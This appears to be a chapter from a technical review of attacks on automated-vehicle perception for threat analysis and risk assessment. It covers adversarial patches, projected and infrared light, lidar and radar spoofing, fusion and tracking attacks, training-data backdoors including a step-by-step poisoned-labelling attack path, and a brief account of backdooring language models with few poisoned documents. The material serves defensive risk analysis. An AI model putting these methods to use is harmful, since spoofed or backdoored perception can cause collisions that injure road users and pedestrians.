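An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimised to mislead a model. An attacker places it on an object or elsewhere in the scene. Traffic signs are a popular target because they are flat and easy to reproduce. Pavlitska and colleagues add that a car can read a sign only with its camera, so lidar and radar cannot correct a mistake.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared attacks with different goals on a YOLO v5 detector they had trained on Chinese road signs. The detector proposes many boxes in an image and gives each one an object probability, which is the probability that it contains an object, and a class probability for each type of sign. To hide a sign, the attacker lowers the object probability. To create one, the attacker starts with a blank image and raises both the object probability and the class probability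 for the desired sign. To misclassify a sign, the attacker keeps the object probability high and lowers the class probability for the correct sign.

The researchers filmed the printed signs from a car travelling at 20 to 30 km/h and ran the detector on the video. In a separate outdoor test, they checked whether the same signs fooled other detectors. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack worked, measured on the models.

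| Goal | YOLO v5, filmed from the car | Faster R-CNN, separate test | CenterNet, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a 40 km/h sign | 96.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| Create a 5 km/h sign | 60.5% | 54.7% | 19.7% |
| Misclassify a 40 km/h sign as any other | 90.5% | 99.8% | 47.8% |
| Misclassify a 40 km/h sign as 60 km/h | 92.9% | 58.6% | 0% |

Hiding a sign worked on all three detectors, but the targeted change from 40 to 60 failed completely on CenterNet. An attacker who does not know which model a car uses therefore has a much better chance of hiding a sign than of replacing it with a chosen one. Jia and colleagues attribute part of the difference to CenterNet's weakness at detecting small, distant signs.

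Image generators have since made false signs more effective. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image matching a text prompt appears. The attack repeatedly adjusts the starting noise to reduce a loss function. One part of the loss penalises the image when the detector is not confident enough that it shows the target sign. Another part keeps the image close to a description that leaves out the features people use to recognise the sign, such as the word "STOP". The result might look like graffiti of a ghost, which a person would not take for a stop sign. The attacker does not have to touch a real sign, because the picture could go on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt.

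The researchers printed their images as posters 60 cm wide and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. Averaged over all conditions, YOLO v5 detected the false sign in 83.3% of frames. For stop signs, the rate was 85.4% in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. For false speed limits, it was above 96% in all three lighting conditions.

These images also transferred better between detectors than an older attack that adjusts individual pixels. In a digital simulation, the older pattern succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was made for but averaged 17.0% across eight detectors, while the generated images averaged 82.7%. Transfer affects the knowledge factor in an attack-potential rating. If a pattern made with a freely available detector also works on the carmaker's model, the attacker needs only public knowledge instead of confidential knowledge, which lowers the sum by 7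 points.

Pavlitska and colleagues list several less conspicuous variants, including patterns that resemble shadows or raindrops and signs that look different from different angles. They also describe a translucent patch on the camera lens that stops a detector from finding stop signs, much as the dotted lens sticker does for other objects.

### Patterns on the road and on objects

An attack on a lane-keeping system must last longer than one that changes a predicted label. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied automated lane centering, a Level 2 function that steers the car along the middle of its lane. The software limits how fast the steering angle can change, so at 45 mph one false camera frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. To leave the lane, the car has to drift 73.5 centimetres on a highway or 28.5 centimetres on a local road. The attack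 must therefore work in many consecutive frames, and every small steering error changes the camera's next view.

Sato and colleagues dealt with this by including a model of the car's motion in the optimisation. The computer predicts how the car will steer in response to a false lane, redraws the road from the new position, and repeats. The loss function guides the optimisation towards patterns that bend the detected lane to one side. The pattern looks like a dirty repair patch and leaves the real lane lines visible. In tests of the lane-centering software OpenPilot on 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time, in no more than 0.903 seconds on average. The researchers put the average driver's reaction time at 2.5 seconds, so even an attentive driver would usually react too late.

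The dirty-patch attacks assumed white-box knowledge of the software. False lane lines require less preparation. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that small stickers on a road without lane markings led a Tesla Model S into the adjacent lane. According to the paper, the dirty patch is more effective, but false lines are a more severe weakness because they are easier to deploy.

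Camouflage extends a pattern over the whole surface of an object so that the attack works from every side. The printed turtle is an early example. Athalye and colleagues computed such patterns using a simple rendering model. For a fixed pose and lighting, the rendered image of a surface pattern $x$ can be written as $Mx + b$, where the matrix $M$ records which parts of the pattern appear in each pixel and $b$ is the background. The attacker can therefore calculate how each spot on the surface affects the classifier's output. In simulation, the classifier gave 200 objects made this way the attacker's chosen label from 83.4% of viewpoints on average. The attack targeted a general image classifier, so the result does not show how well a camouflaged car would evade a driving system's detector. However, Khan and colleagues list studies in which patterned vehicles or road objects misled models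 that estimate distance from camera images.

Colour affects lidar less because lidar measures the shape of a surface, so attackers also design objects with misleading shapes. The studies listed by Khan and colleagues use 3D-printed shapes, cardboard cut-outs and cargo on a car's roof. Depending on its design, such an object can make the detector miss the object itself or the car carrying it, or report something else. The attacker has to bring the object to the road, but needs no access to the victim's car. Most of these studies assume the attacker has full or partial knowledge of the detector.

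### Projected and infrared light

A projector can put a false sign, lane line or pedestrian on a surface without leaving anything behind. The image has no depth, but a detector working from a single camera may accept it as real. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* cites a case in which a drone projected false lane lines onto a road at night and misled a Tesla Model S. This attack creates a false object, and it requires no knowledge of the model's parameters because the projected lines resemble real ones.

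Attackers can also project an adversarial pattern with light so that the perception model misses or misclassifies an object. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that projects the pattern in short bursts to avoid anomaly detection. Daylight reduces the contrast of visible projections, though, and passers-by can see them.

Near-infrared light avoids the second problem. It lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, where people see nothing but many camera sensors still respond. A filter would block it, but Zimmer and colleagues report that carmakers often leave the filter out because it costs money and weakens the camera's view in low light. Their attack places a patterned transparent film in front of an infrared lamp and projects the pattern onto a traffic sign. To predict what the camera will record, they use

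$$I_c = V_c + \rho_c V_r$$

where $V_c$ is the normal value of colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue), $V_r$ is the normal value of the red channel, and $I_c$ is the value under the lamp. The factor $\rho_c$, which they measured, is largest for red and shrinks as the surrounding light gets brighter. The film's dark squares keep parts of the sign at their normal colour while the rest shifts.

The attacker needs only the probabilities the model returns for test images, not its parameters. A program moves some of the squares at random, keeps the change if it shifts the probabilities in the desired direction, and repeats. The equipment costs less than $50.

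The researchers drove past the altered signs with a camera mounted at the rear-view mirror and ran their own models on the video. The success rates on those models were as follows.

| Goal | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any sign read as any other | 84.8% | 84.4% |
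| Sign hidden | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The outdoor tests took place in about 1,000 lux of ambient light. Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 in sunshine, so the infrared results apply to dim conditions, not full daylight. The attack also requires a camera without an infrared-blocking filter. A carmaker knows whether its camera has one, so it can easily check this assumption and record it in the item definition.

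Zimmer and colleagues also ran digital tests of an attacker who cannot query the target model and has to develop the pattern on another one. Patterns developed on their simplest classifier changed that classifier's output about 95% of the time, but worked on three more complex classifiers only about 63% of the time.

An attacker can also aim light at the camera. Zhang and colleagues describe lasers that distort the image so that the model misreads a traffic light, and strong light that makes it misjudge distances. The attacker may not need to know anything about the model, but has to keep the beam on the camera of a moving car.

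### False and missing lidar points

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and measures how long the reflection takes to return. Light covers 30 metres in about 100 nanoseconds, so a reflection arriving after that time places a point 15 metres away. An attacker who fires a matching pulse at the right moment can put a point where there is nothing. If enough of these points form the shape of a car, the detector may report a car.

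According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), the number of points an attacker can control has grown from a few hundred in early attacks to about 7,000 in the strongest injection attack so far. That attack compromised 99% of the points across an 83-degree section of the view. Another attack, high-frequency removal, floods the sensor with rapid pulses so that it fails to record the true reflections. It removed almost every point within an 80-degree section, which could hide a real car. These figures describe the sensor's output and do not show whether a vehicle would crash.

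*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar detectors under attack, models a newer version of the removal attack that emits pulses only while the lidar is scanning the target area, which it varies from 10 to 60 degrees wide. It also distinguishes two kinds of injected phantom object. One keeps its position relative to the victim's car, as if the attacker were driving alongside, and the other stays at a fixed point on the road, as if the attacker were standing at the roadside. The two cases differ in how long the attacker has access to the vehicle, which affects the window of opportunity in a TARA.

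The attacker has to match the lidar's wavelength, pulse width and timing, and keep the laser aimed at the sensor. This mainly requires knowledge of the sensor, although an attacker who also knows the detector can choose more convincing points. Newer lidars make the task harder by checking the timing of reflections or encoding their pulses. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to fake an object less than 5 metres away against a modern sensor and a robust detector.

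Mirrors are a simpler way to attack a lidar. A lidar calculates an object's position as if light travelled in a straight line to the object and back. If a mirror sends the pulse elsewhere, the lidar may receive no reflection from the mirror, or it may place a reflected object behind the mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) presents mirrors as a controllable way to remove or add objects without electronics. The attacker must position the mirrors correctly but does not have to synchronise anything with the lidar.

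### Radar, sound and electromagnetic interference

Automotive radar usually sends a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns from an object at distance $R$, the outgoing frequency has moved on by

$$f = \frac{2SR}{c}$$

where $S$ is the rate at which the frequency rises and $c$ is the speed of light. The radar calculates the distance from this difference. An attacker who transmits an imitation of the chirp with a different delay can therefore create an object at a false distance. Changes from one chirp to the next can also fake its speed.

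Khan and colleagues cite experiments in which Sun and colleagues created phantom obstacles and Hunt and colleagues hid real vehicles from radar. The attacker has to imitate the radar's waveform but does not always need to know its specifications in advance. According to Zhang and colleagues, some attackers listen to the radar's chirps to estimate their length, slope and rhythm. Hiding an object takes a signal strong enough to overwhelm its true echo, which becomes harder with distance. Special reflective materials can also hide an object or create a false one, without a transmitter.

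Sound can affect a camera through its image stabiliser, which detects shaking with a motion sensor and moves the lens or the image to compensate. Sound at a frequency that vibrates the sensor can make it register movement that is not happening, and the correction then blurs a steady image. Khan and colleagues list an acoustic attack by Ji and colleagues that can hide objects, create false ones or cause them to be misclassified. The attack works only on cameras with a susceptible stabiliser, and the attacker needs a loud enough source close to a moving car.

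Zhang and colleagues also describe an attack that requires both sound and a printed patch. Under the EVITA rule for combined actions, the attack is only as feasible as its harder part. An entry for the patch alone would make this attack seem easier than it is.

Strong electromagnetic interference can induce false voltages in a sensor's circuits, causing the sensor to report false measurements or stop working. In work that Zhang and colleagues include, Jin and colleagues used interference to alter a lidar's points and to switch the sensor off. The attacker needs to know which frequencies affect that sensor, but does not need the perception model.

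### Attacks on sensor fusion

Most automated vehicles combine data from several sensors, and researchers often suggest this sensor fusion as a defence. For example, a projected pedestrian has no depth, so lidar should not detect it. In 16 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, the researchers proposed fusion against the attack they had found, often without testing whether it worked. Researchers attacked fusion itself in only six studies.

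Whether fusion helps depends on how the system settles disagreements. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system then matches their results. One common test projects the lidar's box onto the camera image and compares the two boxes:

$$\frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{combined area}} > \tau$$

If the ratio exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the system treats the boxes as the same object. An attacker can exploit the fact that a camera box contains no direct measurement of distance. Suppose a real car is 50 metres away and the attacker adds lidar points for a phantom of the same size, closer to the victim but in the same line of sight. An object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance. If the boxes share a centre, a phantom at 35.4 metres gives a ratio of $(35.4/50)^2 \approx 0.5$. With a threshold just below 0.5, the system would take the camera's box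 for the real car as confirmation of the phantom. Khan and colleagues cite Hallyburton and colleagues' "frustum attack" as one that keeps camera and lidar data consistent in this way. The name refers to the cone-like region that a camera box covers.

An attacker can also deceive several sensors at once. In another study from the survey, Zhu and colleagues designed objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar together. Khan and colleagues themselves simulated an attack that combined infrared light on the camera with false lidar points, producing a phantom that both sensors appeared to confirm. The simulation was entirely digital, so it supports the logic of the attack but does not show that anyone could coordinate it on a road.

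An attack can sometimes succeed even when the sensors disagree. *Seeing is Deceiving* points out that cameras miss real objects in the dark or behind an obstruction. Ignoring every lidar object without a visual match would therefore mean ignoring some real ones, so a system may brake for a phantom as a precaution. But a lidar attack will have little effect on a system that gives the camera the most weight. Many of the attack paths that Zhang and colleagues traced work only if the attacked sensor dominates the fusion. An analyst therefore needs to know the fusion rule to judge whether an attack path is complete.

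### Attacks on tracking and processing time

Perception systems also combine information over time. A tracker links detections in successive frames, estimates each object's speed and predicts where it will go. If a patch shifts a car's detected position slightly in each frame, the tracker may calculate that the car is moving into the next lane. It may keep this false track after the patch stops working.

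Tracking can strengthen or weaken an attack that succeeds in only some frames, so the success rate per frame does not by itself determine the attack's effect. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues use, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames has at most medium continuity, but tracking can raise this to high by filling the gaps. Tracking can also discard a false object that appears in only one frame. For traffic signs, Ma and colleagues note that commercial systems often remember a sign once they have detected it. A false stop sign that appears in only 47.8% of frames at night could therefore still deceive such a system. The same memory should make hiding a sign harder, because a single correct detection may defeat the attack.

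Prediction can also make a distant phantom object dangerous. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to use false lidar points to make a car brake hard. A phantom directly in front of the car would be effective, but sensors make close objects hard to fake. A moving phantom farther away may be more practical, since the system can predict that the phantom will cross the car's path and brake in advance. The attacker has to keep this phantom consistent over many frames.

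Other attacks slow the system down. A detector first produces many overlapping boxes and then compares them to remove duplicates. Comparing every pair of $n$ boxes takes

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes but almost 50 million for 10,000. An attacker can design a pattern that produces as many candidate boxes as possible, or create false objects that the tracker has to follow. The car may then receive accurate information too late to act on it. Zhang and colleagues describe versions using projected patterns and false lidar points. The projected version needs a dark environment, and whether either causes a collision depends on the traffic at that moment. Developers can limit the damage by capping the number of boxes, although a cap could also discard real objects.

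### End-to-end and vision-language driving models

The attacks described so far are designed for systems that separate perception from planning. An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into a planned path. Some of these models generate many candidate paths, score them and select the best. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes patches that disrupt the scoring, so that the model selects an unsafe path even though its candidates include safer ones.

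*Off the Rails* tested the patches on recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. On one drive, the most resistant planner lost 10.2% of its driving score. Another planner lost no more than 3.3% when a single patch was tested across many drives. Both planners were much more vulnerable when the attacker could alter the camera image digitally. *Off the Rails* therefore attributes the small loss across many drives to the difficulty of making one patch work everywhere, rather than to general robustness. Tests on recorded drives also omit the feedback that Sato and colleagues had to model, in which the car's movement changes what its camera records next.

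A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, which can include a description of the road or a driving decision. An attacker can try to make it detect something false and base a driving decision on it. *PhysPatch* (2025) optimises a patch's shape, location and content together, and tests it on 1,000 images, each the first frame of a driving scene. An attack counts as successful only if the model explicitly bases its action on the attacker's false target. The tested models include general-purpose ones such as LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, but none built specifically for driving. Tests on single frames also cannot show whether a false decision would last long enough to affect the car's motion.

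End-to-end models also complicate the threat analysis. In a conventional system, an analyst can write a threat scenario in which a false object enters the list that perception passes to planning. An end-to-end model may have no such list, so the scenario has to go directly from the camera image to the planned path. Without the list, there is also no obvious place to check whether a detected object is plausible.

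### The attacks in TARA terms

Ghosh's asset list covers only a camera and its classifier. Analyzing attacks on other sensors, fusion and tracking requires additional assets, such as the lidar's point cloud and the list of tracked objects. The table applies the STRIDE definitions to the attacks above. An attack that alters how a real object appears counts as tampering, and one that presents something false as genuine counts as spoofing. A fake stop sign and an altered real one therefore lead to different threat scenarios, even if both use a printed pattern.

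| Kind of attack | Asset | Violated property | STRIDE type | Entry point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on a real sign, vehicle or road | Camera vision | Integrity | Tampering | Object in the camera's view |
| Printed false sign or lane line | Camera vision | Authenticity | Spoofing | Object in the camera's view |
| Camouflage or shaped object | Camera vision or lidar point cloud | Integrity | Tampering | Object in the sensors' view |
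| Projected phantom | Camera vision | Authenticity | Spoofing | Light on the road or a nearby surface |
| Infrared pattern on a sign | Camera vision | Integrity | Tampering | Infrared light on the sign |
| Laser or strong light at the camera | Raw image | Integrity or availability | Tampering or denial of service | Camera lens |
| False lidar points | Lidar point cloud | Authenticity | Spoofing | Laser pulses or a mirror |
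| Removed lidar points | Lidar point cloud | Integrity or availability | Tampering or denial of service | Laser pulses or a mirror |
| False radar echo | Radar measurements | Authenticity | Spoofing | Radio signal or reflective material |
| Radar jamming | Radar measurements | Availability | Denial of service | Radio signal |
| Sound | Raw image | Integrity | Tampering | Motion sensor in the camera's stabiliser |
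| Electromagnetic interference | Sensor electronics and measurements | Integrity or availability | Tampering or denial of service | Sensor circuits |
| Attack on fusion | Combined list of objects | Integrity or authenticity | Tampering or spoofing | One or more sensors |
| Attack on tracking | Tracked positions and speeds | Integrity | Tampering | Patch or false sensor data over several frames |
| Attack on processing time | Perception hardware and software | Availability | Denial of service | Pattern or signal that creates many false candidates |
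| Patch against an end-to-end or vision-language model | Camera vision and the resulting path or decision | Integrity | Tampering | Object in the camera's view |

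## Attacks on training data, models and updates

An attacker can plant a hidden fault in a perception model before the car leaves the factory, or later through an update. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, so a TARA has to cover these attacks too. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU member states with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, identifies 107 risks. The 14 it ranks as most serious include a hostile state altering driving software during training, a backdoor in a widely used open-source library, and a malicious over-the-air update. The group knows of no attack on a vehicle's onboard AI so far, though it adds that one would be difficult to prove, so the evidence comes from experiments.

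### How a model learns a backdoor

Some poisoning attacks make a model less accurate in general, which ordinary testing should reveal. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model works normally until a trigger appears. The trigger can be a printed mark or an everyday object. *BadDet+* (2026) cites attacks in which a detector fails to detect anyone wearing a certain T-shirt.

The attacker supplies false examples, and the developer's own training does the rest. Let $D_c$ be the clean examples, with correct labels $y$, and $D_p$ the poisoned ones, with false labels $y'$. With the loss function $J$ from the formula for adversarial examples, training solves

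$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} J\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \sum_{(x,y')\in D_p} J\big(f_\theta(x),\,y'\big)$$

The developer sees a single dataset and doesn't know that it includes the poisoned examples in the second sum. The total of the two sums is lowest for a model that gives the false label only when the trigger is present. Ignoring the trigger would raise the second sum, and always giving the false label would raise the first.

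Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, tested a backdoor attack on segmentation models, which assign a class such as "car" or "road" to every pixel. They used street scenes from the driving dataset BDD100K. They put a small, semi-transparent circle on cars in 20% of the training images and relabelled those cars as road. The trained model then labelled 94% of car pixels as road whenever the circle was present, or 88% when 5% of the images were poisoned. On clean images the model scored 0.631 for accuracy, against 0.632 for a model without the backdoor, so an acceptance test on clean images would not have caught the attack.

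The backdoor worked less well on pedestrians, with 75% of their pixels misclassified as road, and hardly at all on trains, which are rare in the dataset. These results are digital and measured per pixel, so they do not show whether a car would still brake for a pedestrian when a quarter of the pixels are not classified as road. *BadDet+* also reports that artificial triggers often fail in the physical world.

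### How much poisoned data is enough

BDD100K has 10,000 images with segmentation labels, so 5% is at most 500 images. A carmaker with millions of images needs to know whether an attacker would have to poison 5% of them or just a few hundred.

For language models, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text, and that 100 documents were too few. In *SilentCall* (2026), which tested a language model that operates software tools, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

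The experiment on street scenes can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned images matters more for perception, because the dataset stayed the same size and both rose together. If the number is decisive for perception too, collecting more clean images will not weaken the attack.

### False labels and altered recordings

An attacker may only need to change the labels on training images. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who outsources only the labelling, and an attacker who can change labels but has no control over the images or the training. Their trigger is a situation, a person holding an umbrella overhead. They found 1,779 suitable images among the 118,287 (1.5%) in MS-COCO, a general photo collection, and deleted the label for the person in each. Training then penalised the detector for finding people in that position.

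The researchers tested the detector on videos of real people with umbrellas, filmed at distances of 1 to 17 metres and in varied light. The attack succeeded more than 97% of the time in their main tests. It needed a poisoning rate above 0.9%, or about 1,065 images.

Carmakers can also collect training data from customers' cars. An attacker could upload false recordings from a compromised car or stage a scene on a road where these cars drive. A staged scene does little harm if a person labels it correctly. But if the carmaker uses an existing detector to label new images, an evasion attack on the recording car could also put a false label into the training data.

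Some models learn without labels, such as video world models, which learn to predict the next frames of a recorded drive by using the actual frames as the correct answer. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) edited a delivery rider in a yellow helmet into the first four frames of 5% of their training clips (about 1,400). They left the next four frames without the rider, so the model learned that this rider disappears. In tests where the rider was visible in all four opening frames, the model's predicted future omitted the rider 92.5% of the time. In 86.2% of cases, the planning module also chose to drive on when it should have slowed or stopped, although its own training data was clean. The study traced the fault from perception to the planned path, but only in one open-source system and without a vehicle.

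### Models and updates from suppliers

Dede and colleagues observe that third-party pretrained models are now part of the automotive supply chain. A backdoor in such a model can partly survive when a developer adapts the model with clean data. When Zhang, Tian and colleagues did this with clean data amounting to 10% of the dataset, the share of car pixels labelled as road fell only from 94% to 53%. Removing the least active tenth of the channels in the model's last layer instead left the share at 93%. For three-dimensional perception, including lidar, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that researchers have yet to propose a dedicated defence.

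A valid digital signature shows that an update came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show whether a model contains a backdoor, so if the carmaker signs a model that already has one, every car will accept it. The NIS Cooperation Group points out that manufacturers check the content of their own updates, so the existing rules do not adequately cover an intentionally malicious update.

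The group is particularly concerned about governments that could force a manufacturer or supplier to hide such a function. It considers abuse by manufacturers unlikely, because of the legal and commercial consequences, but potentially devastating. It cites a bus operator that discovered in 2025 that the manufacturer of its buses could stop them remotely through an undisclosed function.

### Copying the model

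In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs $x_i$ to the target model $f_\theta$, records its outputs, and trains a copy $g_\phi$ to reproduce them:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_i J\big(g_\phi(x_i),\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The copy can have different parameters as long as it responds similarly. The attacker then has white-box access to the copy and can test any number of patterns on it without going near a car.

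A faithful copy of the target model helps an attacker more when adversarial patterns transfer poorly between models. It would be valuable for the infrared patterns of Zimmer and colleagues, which worked much less often on unfamiliar classifiers. It would add less for the generated traffic signs of Ma and colleagues, which already transfer well. *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) reviewed more than 170 papers and called for more research on transferability.

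A car does not normally give outsiders its perception model's outputs. An attacker would have to read them from the internal network, or take the model's parameters from an update file or the car's memory. A TARA can easily miss this threat, as Ghosh's did. Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues' *Report on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems* lists AI software as a data asset but gives integrity as its only security need.

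### Side channels and memory faults

An attacker who has the hardware can try to recover a model's parameters from a side channel, such as the chip's power consumption, which varies slightly with the numbers the chip processes. The attacker runs the model on known inputs, guesses a parameter, and checks whether the power consumption predicted from that guess matches the measurements. Copying all of a large network's millions of parameters is laborious, but even a partial copy can give the attacker a better starting point.

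Faults can also alter the parameters. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation graphics processor, and used it to damage neural networks. A single flip can be enough to damage a network. In the common 32-bit number format, changing the leading exponent bit of 0.5 from 0 to 1 turns it into about $1.7\times10^{38}$, which can overwhelm everything else the network calculates. *GPUHammer* cites earlier work in which one such flip reduced a model's accuracy by up to 99% and almost half of the parameters were vulnerable.

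To attack a car, an attacker would need to run code on the computer that holds the model, and that computer's memory would need to have the same weakness. Central vehicle computers make the first condition more plausible because many functions share them. The attack would probably break the model, and the car may detect a broken model more easily than a backdoor.

### Where the attacks enter

Most of these attacks target assets that are not on Ghosh's list. The table matches each entry point with an asset and a conventional control. Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it.

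| Entry point | Attack | Asset and property | Control that helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Staged scenes or false recordings | Training images: integrity | Data provenance | A genuine recording of a staged scene |
| Labelling | Deleted or false labels | Labels: integrity | Access control and a log of changes | False labels from an authorised annotator |
| Training | Altered data or training code | Training set and code: integrity | Access control and independent approval of changes | Poison that was already in the data |
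| Supplier delivery | Pretrained model with a backdoor | Parameters: integrity | Supplier's signature and provenance records | A backdoor that the supplier itself put in or overlooked |
| Over-the-air update | Replacement of the model | Model file: integrity | Signed updates | A backdoor from before signing, or a stolen signing key |
| Vehicle computer | Theft of parameters | Parameters: confidentiality | Access control and encrypted storage | Leakage while the model runs |
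| Vehicle computer | Bit flips in memory | Parameters: integrity | Signature check at start-up and error-correcting memory | Flips after the check that the memory cannot correct |

### From a false label to a missed pedestrian

The umbrella experiment can be the basis for an attack path. Suppose a carmaker outsources its labelling. The asset is the set of labels, and the threat scenario is that someone at the supplier deletes labels so that the detector misses certain pedestrians. The damage scenario is a collision with one of them, which has a severe safety impact.

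1. The attacker works for the labelling company or takes over an employee's account. Access control stops outsiders, but not this employee.
2. The attacker deletes the labels of people under umbrellas in 1.5% of the images.
3. The carmaker checks 100 random images. The chance that at least one is poisoned is $1-0.985^{100}\approx 78\%$. But the reviewer would see a single missing label, which looks like an ordinary mistake.
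4. The detector learns the backdoor during training and passes its acceptance test. If the same supplier also labelled the test images, the test may even count a missed pedestrian as correct.
5. The carmaker signs the model and sends it to its cars, which accept it.
6. On a rainy day, a pedestrian with an umbrella crosses the road. The camera detector reports nobody, and planning receives no reason to stop.

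Zhao and colleagues' results support the attack path up to the missed detection, though they used a general photo collection instead of a carmaker's data. Whether the car hits the pedestrian depends on its other sensors and, at SAE Level 2, on the driver.

The carmaker can block the attack path at step 3 by having a second company label a sample independently and looking for patterns in the disagreements. It can also test the detector separately on pedestrians with umbrellas, strollers or unusual clothing, using labels from another source, but these tests find only the triggers that somebody thinks to include.

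Rating feasibility by attack vector does not suit this path, because the annotator may never come near a vehicle.

### One place or a whole fleet

A stickered stop sign can affect only the cars that pass it before someone cleans it, whereas a poisoned model goes to every car that receives the update. Suppose 100 vulnerable cars pass the sign each day, while 500,000 cars carry the umbrella backdoor and each encounters a pedestrian who triggers it once a month. The sticker then has 100 chances a day to cause harm, and the backdoor has about 16,700, wherever the cars are.

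How widely a backdoor is triggered depends on how common its trigger is. A common object such as an umbrella can set it off without the attacker being there. If the trigger is a rare printed symbol, the whole fleet is vulnerable, but the attacker has to display the symbol, so each incident remains local. The attacker can still reuse the symbol anywhere without new work on the model.

The impact scale in a TARA does not account for the number of vehicles exposed to an attack. Its highest safety rating, severe, already covers a single fatal crash, so the sticker and the fleet-wide backdoor can receive the same impact rating. If the analyst considers poisoning less feasible, the backdoor may even receive the lower risk value. A carmaker that wants to prioritize fleet-wide attacks has to record the number of exposed vehicles separately.

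The carmaker can also use updates to repair the whole fleet at once, but it first has to discover the backdoor and find a clean version to restore. Provenance records help because they show which images came from the compromised supplier and which models were trained on them.

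## The case for keeping the standard procedure and improving its inputs

A carmaker could analyse attacks on perception without changing any step of the TARA. An attack that puts stickers on a stop sign has every element the procedure requires: an asset (what the camera sees), a damage scenario (a collision at the junction) and an attack path whose feasibility an analyst can score. ISO/SAE 21434 also lets companies choose how they look for threats. Ghosh did not list the training data as an asset or the theft of the classifier as a threat, but the standard allowed both. Those gaps came from the inputs, and a new procedure alone would not have filled them.

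ISO and SAE took five years to write the present standard, and carmakers, suppliers and approval authorities now know it. A separate procedure for AI would probably have its own risk scale, so a carmaker deciding how to spend a limited security budget would have to compare a poisoned detector on one scale with a hacked gateway on another.

People who take this view accept that the inputs need work. Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies*, narrowed 3,929 search results to 23 publications and found that most methods treat Levels 3, 4 and 5 as equally risky. They also object that the scores depend on experts, who may be over- or underconfident. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against the standard, say it is challenging to judge whether varied approaches are adequate.

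### TARA+ and the missing driver

*TARA+* (2019), by Bolovinou, Atmaca and colleagues, changes the impact rating by adding controllability, which is how well the driver, the automated system or both could keep an attack under control. A HARA already includes a similar rating for faults. The researchers applied the method to two Level 3 functions, Urban Chauffeur and Highway Chauffeur, and included attacks that modify road infrastructure, a category that would cover an altered sign.

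Benyahya and colleagues consider TARA+ unsuitable for Levels 4 and 5 because no driver has to intervene at those levels. The automated system's ability to control the attack would still count, but it would help little against an attack on perception unless the car has an independent source of information, such as a map. The analyst would have to check that the same attack cannot also compromise that source.

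A human driver may do little to prevent the harm. In the dirty-road experiments, the simulated car usually left its lane before an average driver could have reacted, so an analyst who lowered the impact rating because someone was at the wheel would underrate that attack.

### Privacy in TARA 2.0

TARA 2.0, proposed by Benyahya and colleagues for automation Levels 4 and 5, keeps the standard's steps but changes their inputs. Besides confidentiality, integrity and availability, analysts consider three privacy goals: unlinkability (nobody can connect the data to a person), accountability (someone can prove who did what) and compliance with privacy rules. These goals matter for perception because cameras film people in the street.

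To find the threats, analysts combine STRIDE with LINDDUN, a checklist of seven privacy threats, and merge two overlapping pairs, which leaves eleven types. One merger is odd because TARA 2.0 puts opposites under one heading. Repudiation, in STRIDE, means that someone can deny an action, which is a security problem, while non-repudiation, in LINDDUN, means that someone cannot deny an action, which can be a privacy problem.

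Analysts then rate the impact of each attack path, whereas the standard rates each damage scenario. The impact is a weighted sum:

$$I=\sum_{j\in\{s,f,o,p\}} w_j\,i_j$$

The four impacts $i_j$ keep their usual values from 0 to 100, but experts choose the weights $w_j$, between 0 and 10. For privacy, both numbers come from a table based on how sensitive the data are, how easily someone could link them to a person, and how well techniques such as anonymisation protect them. *An Enhanced Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, 2024) gives the values. A total of 20 counts as moderate, 100 as major and 1,000 as severe. The last column below shows the result if the attack harms only privacy.

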